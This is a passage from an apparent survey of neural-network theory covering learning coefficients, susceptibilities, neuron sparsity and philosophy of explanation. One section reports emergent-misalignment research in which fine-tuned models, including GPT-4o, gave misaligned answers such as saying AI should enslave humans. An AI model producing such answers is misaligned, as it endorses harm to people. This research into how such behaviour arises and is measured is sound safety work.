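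If the loss rises quadratically in each of d independent directions, λ is d/2. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, and a flat direction contributes nothing. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give the example of two weights, u and v, with loss (u + v)². Only the sum of the weights affects the loss, so λ is 1/2 rather than 1.

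The theory's central result concerns a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples. The free energy of a solution is minus the logarithm of the probability weight that the learner gives to its neighbourhood. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss. The learner prefers the solution with the lowest free energy. Suppose that one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another, but a learning coefficient 40 lower. The simpler solution wins until 0.01n exceeds 40 ln n, at about 43,000 examples, and then the learner switches to the more accurate one. If both have the same loss, the simpler solution wins by a factor of about n raised to the difference in λ.

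Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate λ by sampling weight settings near the trained one, w\*. The sampling algorithm follows the loss downhill with added noise and a pull back towards w\*. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*),

where 1/(nβ) acts as the temperature. This resembles measuring how much heat a material absorbs. In physics, each quadratic direction holds an average energy of half the temperature, so d such directions raise the average loss by d/(2nβ), and the formula returns d/2.

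### Stages of training in small models

Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while training a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. They divided training into stages at the points where the curve of λ briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model.

| Training steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicting the next token from the current one alone |
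| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Together with previous-token heads, they form the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a phrase that has appeared once in the text. Other training runs went through similar stages.

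The free energy formula suggests why learning might happen in stages, but it did not predict these particular stages. λ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, whereas in the standard account the learner moves to more complex solutions as data accumulate. Hoogland and colleagues consider such decreases an open problem. The theory also defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, which a network has not reached partway through training. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 overview for mathematicians, adds that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to gradient descent.

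Hoogland and colleagues also studied a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns linear functions from examples in its input. In two later stages, λ fell and the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The fall in λ indicated that the model was changing, but only tests on unusual inputs revealed how. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the evidence for λ as largely retrospective, because researchers match its changes to known events after training. Nobody had yet used it to predict a transition.

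### Susceptibilities

The learning coefficient of a whole model does not show which part is changing or which data are responsible. To find out, *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses susceptibilities, which in physics measure how strongly a system responds to a small outside influence. In the Curie-Weiss magnet at b = 0.8, for example, a weak field h produces a magnetisation of about 5h. The same factor of 5 appears in the magnetisation's variance without a field, which is 5/N, so one can calculate the response from the fluctuations alone.

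In a language model, the influence is a slight increase in how often the training data contain token y after context x, and the fluctuations come from the sampled weight settings. The susceptibility of a component, such as one attention head, is

χ = −Cov(overall loss when only this component varies, loss on y after x minus overall loss).

When the value is negative, changes to the head that harm the model overall also tend to make y less likely, so the head supports this prediction; when the value is positive, the head works against it.

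Baker and colleagues computed these values for the 16 heads of the same 3-million-parameter model on many thousands of tokens, and searched for the main patterns in the resulting table. The strongest pattern, which all heads shared, reflected word boundaries and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest in all four training runs, so a description that kept only the strongest pattern would have missed the circuit.

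Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, tracked the susceptibilities during training. While the induction heads were forming, between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second pattern's share of the variance among repeated phrases rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. These aggregate measurements also revealed a new structure, in which spaces that follow other spaces form a separate group, arranged by how many spaces came before. The model apparently counts them, possibly with many heads at once, but Wang and colleagues have no mechanistic explanation of how.

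Larger models contain many more such groups. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) analysed 780,000 tokens in context with Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for emphasis fell into different clusters, while different variable names after a multiplication sign shared one. About half of the clusters matched features that another method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in the activations of a 70-million-parameter model. The clusters remained recognisable in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but direct searches in the larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated the method on frontier models.

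### Changing what a model learns

Finding known structures is a weak test because researchers can often find a measure that fits afterwards. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) ran a stronger test by using susceptibilities to choose changes to the training data and predict their effects. They first changed the weight of the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model, training four models for each setting. Ignoring these tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Counting them four times made the heads form sooner and often produced three of them instead of the usual one or two.

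In their other main experiment, transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore reach perfect training accuracy by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that checks the nesting rejects them.

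Both rules have the same training loss, so the free energy formula favours the one with the smaller learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet measured which training strings would raise each rule's coefficient and added similar strings, which both rules classify correctly, to the data. They then trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
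|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 31% |
| With almost nested strings | higher for nesting | higher for nesting | 0.4% |
| With almost equal counts | higher for counting | lower for both, mostly for nesting | 50% |

With almost nested strings, all 100 models learned to count. With almost equal counts, more models learned nesting, as Wang and Murfet wanted, but the coefficients changed in a way they had not predicted. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a theory of small responses. Even so, the relative sizes of the coefficients correctly indicated how behaviour would shift on strings missing from the training data. This required knowing both rules and having trained models that followed each one, which is much easier for brackets than for ordinary text.

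### A test in a billion-parameter model

Most of the work on susceptibilities comes from the research organisation Timaeus. Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the geometry of the loss with a circuit they had identified separately in Pythia-1B. The task was again to match brackets. The model had been trained on ordinary text and code, and it chose the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time.

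Ji and colleagues found that the standard way of estimating λ fails for models of this size. With the usual settings, the sampling moves each weight by several times its own magnitude and changes the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determines the estimate. They therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stay the same, and compared the estimates with the curvature of the loss.

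For a purely quadratic loss, the estimate is half the sum of

μ/(μ + t)

over all directions, where μ is the curvature in a direction and t is a threshold set by the sampling. This has the same form as the fraction of a mode that a fixed-feature network learns. Directions with curvature far above t count one half each, and those far below hardly count. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of t as well as on the network.

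The researchers measured all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 blocks of ordinary neurons) at 154 points during training. When a component's total curvature changed, the effect of removing it tended to change as well, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. This result is for curvature, which is a simpler quantity than λ, and most of the relationship was a trend shared by the whole model. The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not track a circuit component's growth after the component had formed. Geometric measurements can therefore help researchers choose which components to study, but experiments are still needed to identify the circuit.

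### Order parameters for broad misbehaviour

Other researchers define order parameters directly from a model's answers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

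Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later reproduced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 500 million parameters by fine-tuning them on data such as bad medical advice. They found that a very simple change to the weights was enough to cause it. The direction of this change turned abruptly during fine-tuning, which they describe as a phase transition.

Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, study how a language model's answers change during a behavioral phase transition. Their order parameters are plain-English questions about each answer, such as whether it is aligned or how verbose it is, and another language model judges the answers on these questions. They also measure the total change in the distribution of answers and calculate how much of it each question captures. For example, if the share of aligned answers falls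 from 98% to 70%, the distributions differ by 0.28 on alignment. If the full distributions differ by 0.56 on the same scale, alignment accounts for half of the change.

Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed later in fine-tuning than the peak in the training gradient's size suggested, so an auditor who watched only the gradient would get the timing wrong. Their order parameters describe behaviour directly, but no theory predicts when they will change or what value they will reach. The comparison with a physical phase transition is also incomplete, because a magnet's transition becomes sharper as the number of spins grows, and an abrupt change in a few models does not show that transitions in language models sharpen with size.

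### What each law predicts

The table shows where each of these quantities comes from and whether it helps predict a model's behaviour on a given kind of input.

| Quantity | Derived or fitted | What it predicts | Behaviour on a given kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Form and constants fitted | Loss of a larger model | No |
| Best learning rate under muP | Scaling with width derived, constant fitted | Good settings for a wider model | No |
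| Learning coefficient | Free energy formula derived, values estimated | Which of several solutions a Bayesian learner prefers | Only if someone knows how each solution behaves |
| Susceptibilities | Response formula derived, patterns found in data | How a change in the data affects a component | Partly, through the tokens that a component supports or opposes |
| Share of misaligned answers | Measured directly | Similar answers to similar questions | Yes, for questions like those tested |

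The most successful predictions concern training as a whole. muP is the clearest case of an infinite-width theory that practitioners use, but two models with the same width and learning rate can behave quite differently if their data differ. Quantities that describe behaviour more closely require researchers to know more in advance, such as which rules compete in the bracket task or which questions to ask after fine-tuning. An auditor could not use any of these quantities to find a harmful response that occurs only on inputs nobody has thought to test.

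## How dense and how specialised trained networks are

Averaging over neurons works only if many neurons do each job, so it fails when neurons specialise. The literature does not make clear whether language models meet this condition, partly because it uses "dense" in three senses. Weights are dense if few of them are zero, which can be checked by counting. A behaviour is dense if many components contribute to it, which researchers test by switching components off. Concepts are dense if several unrelated ones share a neuron, and researchers look for this by studying what activates the neuron and what it adds to the model's output.

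A network can be dense in one of these ways but not another. A neuron with a single clear function may have thousands of non-zero weights, and one prediction may depend on thousands of such neurons.

### Models trained with few weights

Nearly all the weights in an ordinary transformer are non-zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each weight matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

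They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm removed as many parts of the model as it could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. It removed a part by freezing it at its average activation over the training text. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Each circuit was also necessary for its task, since switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance.

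The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron is active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the quotation-mark neuron to locate the opening mark, then copies the other neuron's value to the end of the string. Each job is done by a single neuron, and the training method encourages this because spreading a concept over extra neurons has no benefit in a model with few connections. Sparse training therefore makes circuits easier to find by removing the repetition that averaging requires, so its results are weak evidence about how many neurons share a job in a dense model.

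Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close nested lists incorrectly. The model failed this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. So a circuit found in a sparse model can help predict a failure in a dense one, at least for a task this simple.

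At a fixed total number of weights, the sparser models predicted text less well, although making the models larger improved the trade-off between sparsity and capability. Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while current language models have billions.

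*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This result would be expected under mean-field theory, because only the combined effect of many weights matters in a dense network. But it would also be expected if each weight in a dense network served several unrelated purposes.

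### How many neurons a behaviour needs

Circuits in ordinary models can also be small. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons outside its attention layers. They tested subject-verb agreement, such as whether the model prefers "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and froze the others at their average activation.

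They judged each circuit by two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that remains when only the circuit is left running. Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit is frozen, so it should be close to zero. Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and the gap is zero with every neuron frozen. A circuit that gives a gap of 3.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.95. If the rest of the model gives a gap of 0.2 with the circuit frozen, completeness is 0.05. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures, and a sparse autoencoder would need at least as many features.

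Predicting text in general takes far more neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. The table gives the results for the models without experts.

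| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the model grows, so larger models are sparser in relative terms. But the number needed still grows about 20-fold, because the total number of neurons grows 36-fold.

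The figures of 200 and 286,000 are compatible because they come from different tests. Arora and colleagues required their circuit to reproduce only the preference between two verbs, in sentences built from a template. They also held the unused neurons at their average activation, which preserves much of what the sentences have in common. inneratom-ai set the unused neurons to zero and required good predictions for every token. A small circuit for one contrast can therefore depend on many other neurons that the researchers hold constant.

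A 2.9% rise in loss can also represent a large drop in ability. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, it would raise Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.99. The law predicts the same loss of 1.99 for a model with half the parameters and half the training data, which takes a quarter of the computation to train. The conversion will differ for other models.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, applied this kind of conversion to sparse autoencoders. When an autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations at one point in a model, the model usually performed only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq also suggested that 5% of a large model's circuits might be enough to get many common predictions roughly right. If so, an explanation could account for most of the model's average performance while omitting most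 of its mechanisms.

High coverage scores also need a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A convincing circuit should score clearly better than the best circuit the same search finds in an untrained network.

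### How many jobs a neuron has

For several years most researchers thought that neurons were the wrong units to study. Anthropic (2023) studied a small model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation was superposition, which a network would need if it had to represent more concepts than it had neurons.

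Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and earlier helped find some of the best-known examples of superposition. The essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In these audits, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The two poles of a neuron can have different jobs, so the 90% figure does not apply directly to neurons.

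Many apparent mixtures turn out to be one concept and others that developed from it. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then during training came to respond to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An observer who saw only the finished neuron might think these responses were unrelated. The 90% figure depends on whether the auditor counts such responses as related, and on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. Cammarata presents the figure as a rough guide.

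Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's general view but does not test the 90% estimate, because a neuron could still contribute two unrelated concepts at different times.

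Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Given a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage or a random piece of text would activate the neuron. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description recovered 73% of the performance that such a replacement could restore. The descriptions work best for strong activations, which also have most of the effect on later layers.

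According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. A large share of neurons could be readable even if researchers understand little of the network, because a list of neurons does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these results hold for those companies' unpublished architectures. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate but has not yet done so.

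Even if neurons mostly have one job, concepts may still overlap in the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every transformer layer reads from and adds to. In Llama 3.1 8B this list has 4,096 entries, about one for every 112 neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the need for compression is much greater in the residual stream than in the neurons, and that packing concepts together in the neurons as well would create too much interference. On this view, a network can have specialised neurons and still be densely connected, because each neuron receives a mixture of signals from a great many others.

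### Many neurons per job or few

If most neurons have one job, researchers can label the parts of a circuit directly, without first training an autoencoder to find them. But averaging depends on how many neurons share each job, which can't be determined from the number of jobs per neuron. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a token could be split into 1,000 for each of 286 jobs, in which case averaging would work well. Each could also have a different job, which would leave nothing to average. All the measurements by Cammarata and inneratom-ai are consistent with both possibilities.

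A direct test of whether a group of neurons contributes to the same task would be to remove a random half of them and double the output of the rest. If the standard deviation of the neurons' contributions is about equal to their mean, the group's total output typically changes by about 3% with 1,000 neurons and about 30% with ten. If one neuron produces all the output, the total either falls to zero or doubles.

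The effects of removing neurons one at a time also provide a rough answer. If all the effects e have the same sign, the effective number of neurons is

(Σ e)²/Σ e².

For 200 neurons with equal effects, this measure is 200. If one neuron supplies half of the total effect and the others share the rest equally, it is only about 4. The circuits for verb agreement would be convenient to start with, because Arora and colleagues already score each neuron's effect. The calculation would have to treat each step separately, since 200 neurons with equal effects could each be performing a different one.

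No published study appears to have made either measurement systematically in a language model. Gao and colleagues came close when they removed a few apparently redundant parts of the bracket circuit by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that merging parts this way can hide superposition, although they think it was harmless here. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so most facts don't depend on a single neuron. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, but they may contribute different information, whereas averaging requires interchangeable neurons.

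Some evidence suggests that wider networks use their extra neurons to make finer distinctions, not only to duplicate existing neurons. Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network over a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. In the mean-field limit, the task stays fixed as the width grows, so each job gets more neurons. But a network that uses its extra neurons for finer distinctions may have no more neurons per job than a small one.

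Sparse activity further reduces the number of neurons available for averaging. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, neurons have most of their effect when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. If 1,000 neurons share a job and each is strongly active 3% of the time, independently of the others, only about 30 are strongly active at once. Their combined output then fluctuates by about 18%, compared with the 3% one might expect from 1,000 neurons. Neurons that share a job may instead become active together, which would make their average more reliable when the job is needed.

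At the other extreme, a single neuron can sometimes change a model's behaviour completely. The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) amplified each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B in turn, in both directions, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. But the added signal was 0.5 to 1.25 times the normal size of the whole residual stream. The experiment shows what a neuron's output can do at that strength. Testing whether the model normally relies on the neuron would require removing it.

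Density and specialisation may also differ between parts of the same model. In ARC's 432-weight network, a few neurons had recognisable individual roles, while most of the others were densely connected. A theory of such a network would have to identify the specialised neurons first, then treat them as separate variables and average only over the rest.

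## What a person understands from an aggregate explanation

Even when a few macro-variables describe a network well, how much a person learns from them depends on the question. If a network tells cats from dogs in photographs with 95% accuracy, someone might want to predict that accuracy, or how it would change with half as many training photographs. They might also ask why the network learned the shapes of the animals rather than the furniture behind them, or why it called one particular cat a dog. The table assesses the three main kinds of aggregate theory on each of these four questions.

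| What the person wants to do | Fixed-feature (kernel) theory | Mean-field theory | Cumulant propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a quantity | Average test error | When features appear and how neurons are distributed | Average output of one network |
| Say what would change it | Effect of more data or different labels | Effect of data, noise and width | Only by recalculating |
| See why one outcome occurred rather than another | Why some patterns are learned before others | Why a network does or does not learn features | Partly, by leaving out cumulants |
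| Follow one decision | As a weighted sum over training examples | Only if the structure of the task is known | No |

### Seeing consequences without calculating

A computer can predict a quantity without anybody understanding it. The philosopher Henk de Regt counts a phenomenon as understood if it has an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent, according to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they are able to use it, which they show by recognising its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. This ability depends on their skills as well as on the theory.

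A person can easily see from the theory of the magnet that strong coupling favours order, even without solving m = tanh(bm). Someone who knows about the learning threshold can reason the same way about the fixed-feature theory. More examples lower the threshold, so the network learns weaker patterns, and a target made of very weak patterns, such as parity, must need a great deal of data. In the mean-field theory of modular addition, lower noise strengthens the term that favours waves, so waves should appear as the noise falls.

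A person can understand how cumulant propagation estimates a network's average output without understanding the network. They can see without calculating that the method should become more accurate as the network gets wider and less accurate as it gets deeper. But at width 256, the second-order version tracks 32,896 variances and covariances in every layer, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the average output will be 0.2 or 0.8.

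The review's objection is that just-so stories, which people make up to fit facts they already know, seem able to meet de Regt's conditions. Researchers who search through enough of a neural network's macro-variables after training will probably find one that moved when the behaviour changed. An intuitive story about that variable would be consistent and fit the networks it was made for. A safer test is to predict the result of a new experiment, as Wang and Murfet did when they changed a model's training data to favour one bracket rule over another.

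De Regt's *Scientific understanding* (2014) argues that the crucial condition for understanding is that a theory be intelligible. The theory need not be true, which leaves room for idealised and even fictional models. This suits a field whose theories describe infinitely wide networks. But the account has trouble with an old puzzle. One can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, yet the shadow does not seem to explain the height. According to the review, de Regt accepts that in some contexts it does. The difference between calculating and explaining matters to anyone who wants to change a network's behaviour, because a macro-variable may track the behaviour without causing it, as the shadow's length tracks the pole's height.

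### What would change the result

James Woodward, in his interventionist account, deals with the flagpole by considering what would happen if somebody changed one thing and left the rest alone. Cutting the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp leaves the pole unchanged. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) bases explanation on relationships that continue to hold under such changes, whether or not they are laws of nature. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, writes that on this approach a generalisation has more explanatory power if it can be used to answer a wider range of questions about what would have happened otherwise.

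Mean-field theory does well on this test. In the cubic task of Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, a network with 700 neurons needs 3,000 examples to begin learning the cubic part. Anyone who knows their formula can quickly work out that doubling the width to 1,400 should raise this number to 3,000 × √2, or about 4,240, if everything else stays the same.

The fixed-feature theory gives the exact effect of changing the training labels, but it does not predict what would happen if training changed the hidden features. With cumulant propagation, a person can change any weight and recalculate the average output. Doing this for each weight in the 256-wide network would give 327,680 results, and the person would still have to find a pattern in them.

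We can use a list of every weight to answer all the questions that a macro-variable lets us answer, and many more. If explanations are better the more questions they let us answer, the complete list should be the best explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that Woodward's approach favours either explanations at too low a level, such as this list, or explanations at so high a level that they are almost empty. An almost empty explanation of a neural network's answer would be that its weights were among those that give this answer.

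In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) responds to such criticisms by reformulating the proportionality condition, which roughly requires an explanation to include the details that make a difference and omit the rest. The paper also introduces conditional irrelevance, which applies to a detail that makes no further difference once the higher-level facts are given. *Autonomy generalised* develops this idea to cover cases where the higher-level facts make only some details irrelevant.

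In Vaintrob and Hänni's cloned networks, for example, changing one weight alters a neuron's sum unless another weight from the same group of clones changes by the opposite amount. Each weight therefore affects the sum only by changing the average weight from its group.

Woodward's answer gives macro-variables a stronger justification than brevity. Researchers can test it by altering the details of a network while holding its macro-variables fixed, then checking whether the behaviour stays the same. A network with specialised neurons would often fail this test, because damaging a crucial neuron could change the behaviour even if the other neurons were adjusted to keep the layer's average the same.

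### Why one outcome and not another

Mean-field theory explains why the spins in a cold magnet align, but not why they point up rather than down. The equation is symmetric between the two directions, and which one occurs depends on details that the theory leaves out. Similarly, the mean-field account of modular addition explains why neurons carry waves, but it treats all frequencies alike, so it cannot explain why one network uses frequency 5 and another 7.

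The physicist Philip Anderson built a general argument on such cases in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". The laws that govern atoms favour neither left nor right. A small molecule such as ammonia preserves this symmetry by switching between its two forms billions of times a second, but a sugar molecule stays left-handed or right-handed. Describing large molecules therefore requires the concept of handedness. Anderson concluded that even if everything can be reduced to simple laws, we can't necessarily start from those laws and work out the rest, and that each scale needs its own concepts.

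Neural networks fit Anderson's argument unusually well. Simon and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers know the exact rule by which a network learns and can record every weight, activation and gradient. The result is still hard to understand because it is so complex. The physicist Steven Weinberg replied to arguments like Anderson's that higher-level laws still hold because of lower-level ones, even when nobody can derive them. A more important limitation here is that Anderson's argument gives a reason to expect new concepts at the scale of a whole network, but no reason to expect only a few of them, or to expect them to be averages.

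Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, ask how a drastically simplified model can explain anything. One example is a model fluid of identical particles that hop along the lines of a grid and collide according to simple rules. Real fluids contain no such particles, yet the model reproduces how they flow. Batterman and Rice argue that its explanatory power comes from an account of why the differences between these systems are irrelevant to their large-scale behaviour, rather than from features the model shares with real fluids.

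An infinitely wide network can serve as a minimal model in this sense if a theorem or experiment shows that its differences from a finite network are irrelevant. Vaintrob and Hänni's subsampling argument partly shows this for the functions their theorem covers. Without such a result, a model's simplicity is not evidence that it explains a real network.

Marc Lange objected that belonging to the same class is a symmetrical relation, so if the grid model explains the real fluid, the fluid should explain the model equally well. He also argued that class membership is itself a shared feature, so the account may not differ from those Batterman and Rice reject. *Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2022) replies that these objections mistake what the model is meant to explain. On this reading, the model helps to explain why many different systems behave alike, rather than explaining one particular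 fluid by resembling it. In later work, Rice similarly justifies minimal models by their membership of a universality class, a set of systems that show the same large-scale behaviour despite having different causes and mechanisms.

There is some evidence for such classes among neural networks. Simon and colleagues describe experiments with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Models with different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same starting noise. Networks trained on different tasks also often develop similar representations, although Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 result that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

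The reply to Lange is convincing, but it limits what a minimal model can explain about an individual network, because networks in the same class can work in different ways. Some transformers add by the Clock algorithm and others by the Pizza algorithm, and both kinds get the sums right. A person who knows only why such networks succeed cannot tell which algorithm a particular network uses.

### Following one decision

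The fixed-feature theory does better on individual decisions than its neglect of learned features might suggest. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, if the output starts at zero. Suppose that the training set contains two perpendicular inputs of equal length, labelled 1 and −1, and that a new input of the same length has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with them. For a wide ReLU network with two hidden layers, the prediction is

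0.59 × 1 + 0.38 × (−1) = 0.21.

Without the second training example it would have been 0.68. One can therefore calculate how much each training example contributed to the decision. Simon and colleagues list such methods, which use the neural tangent kernel to attribute a model's outputs to its training data, among the existing practical uses of theory.

But with a million training examples, the sum has a million terms. The weights depend only on similarities that the kernel fixed before training. They might show that a cat's photograph resembled many photographs of dogs, but not whether its ears or its fur was responsible.

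In a mean-field account, a person can follow a decision if they know what the groups of neurons do. In modular addition, for example, someone who knows how waves add up can see why the right answer gets the highest score. The general equations for deep networks also give an output for each input, but they do so through large tables of kernels, with no similar explanation of the steps.

Vaintrob and Greenspan argue that all interpretation depends on idealised models. When researchers say they have interpreted a mechanism, they mean that they understand an idealised model and that it explains the real network's behaviour well. Progress then requires a large collection of such models, which Vaintrob and Greenspan compare to a recipe book. On this view, a person understands the idealised model and has to check each time how far that understanding applies to the real network.

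For modular addition, the idealised model of Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel gives a reader the right idea of how the network adds but the wrong idea of what one neuron does. Someone who took their theory literally would expect removing one neuron to weaken nearly all the waves slightly. In the networks that He and colleagues trained, each neuron has a single frequency, so removing one would weaken one wave by roughly 2% and leave the rest unchanged.

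Cumulant propagation does not help explain single decisions, because it averages over them. If the input distribution shrinks to one input, every variance becomes zero and the calculation becomes an ordinary run of the network, which returns the decision without explaining it.

### Understanding how a network came about

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but training then produces millions of weights. In "What does it mean to understand a neural network?" (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording concluded that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them, which specifies the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, than through their trained weights. They conjectured that the same is true of brains.

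This kind of understanding is useful to designers, who want to know what a different objective or learning rule would do. It is much less useful for explaining what one network has learned. The same 100 lines of code can produce a network that sorts animals or tumours, depending on the data.

Simon and colleagues want to turn knowledge of the training process into a quantitative science, which they call learning mechanics. Just as ordinary mechanics describes how forces move objects through space, learning mechanics would describe how the data, the task and the learning rule move a network through the space of possible weights. They want it to predict measurable quantities, be intuitive, and be explicit about where it fails. They do not want it to describe everything, because a complete description would be as large as the thing it describes.

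Some proponents of learning mechanics compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the search for circuits and features) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They concede that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer important questions of meaning on its own. Meaningful functions, such as one that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, are hard to express in mathematics.

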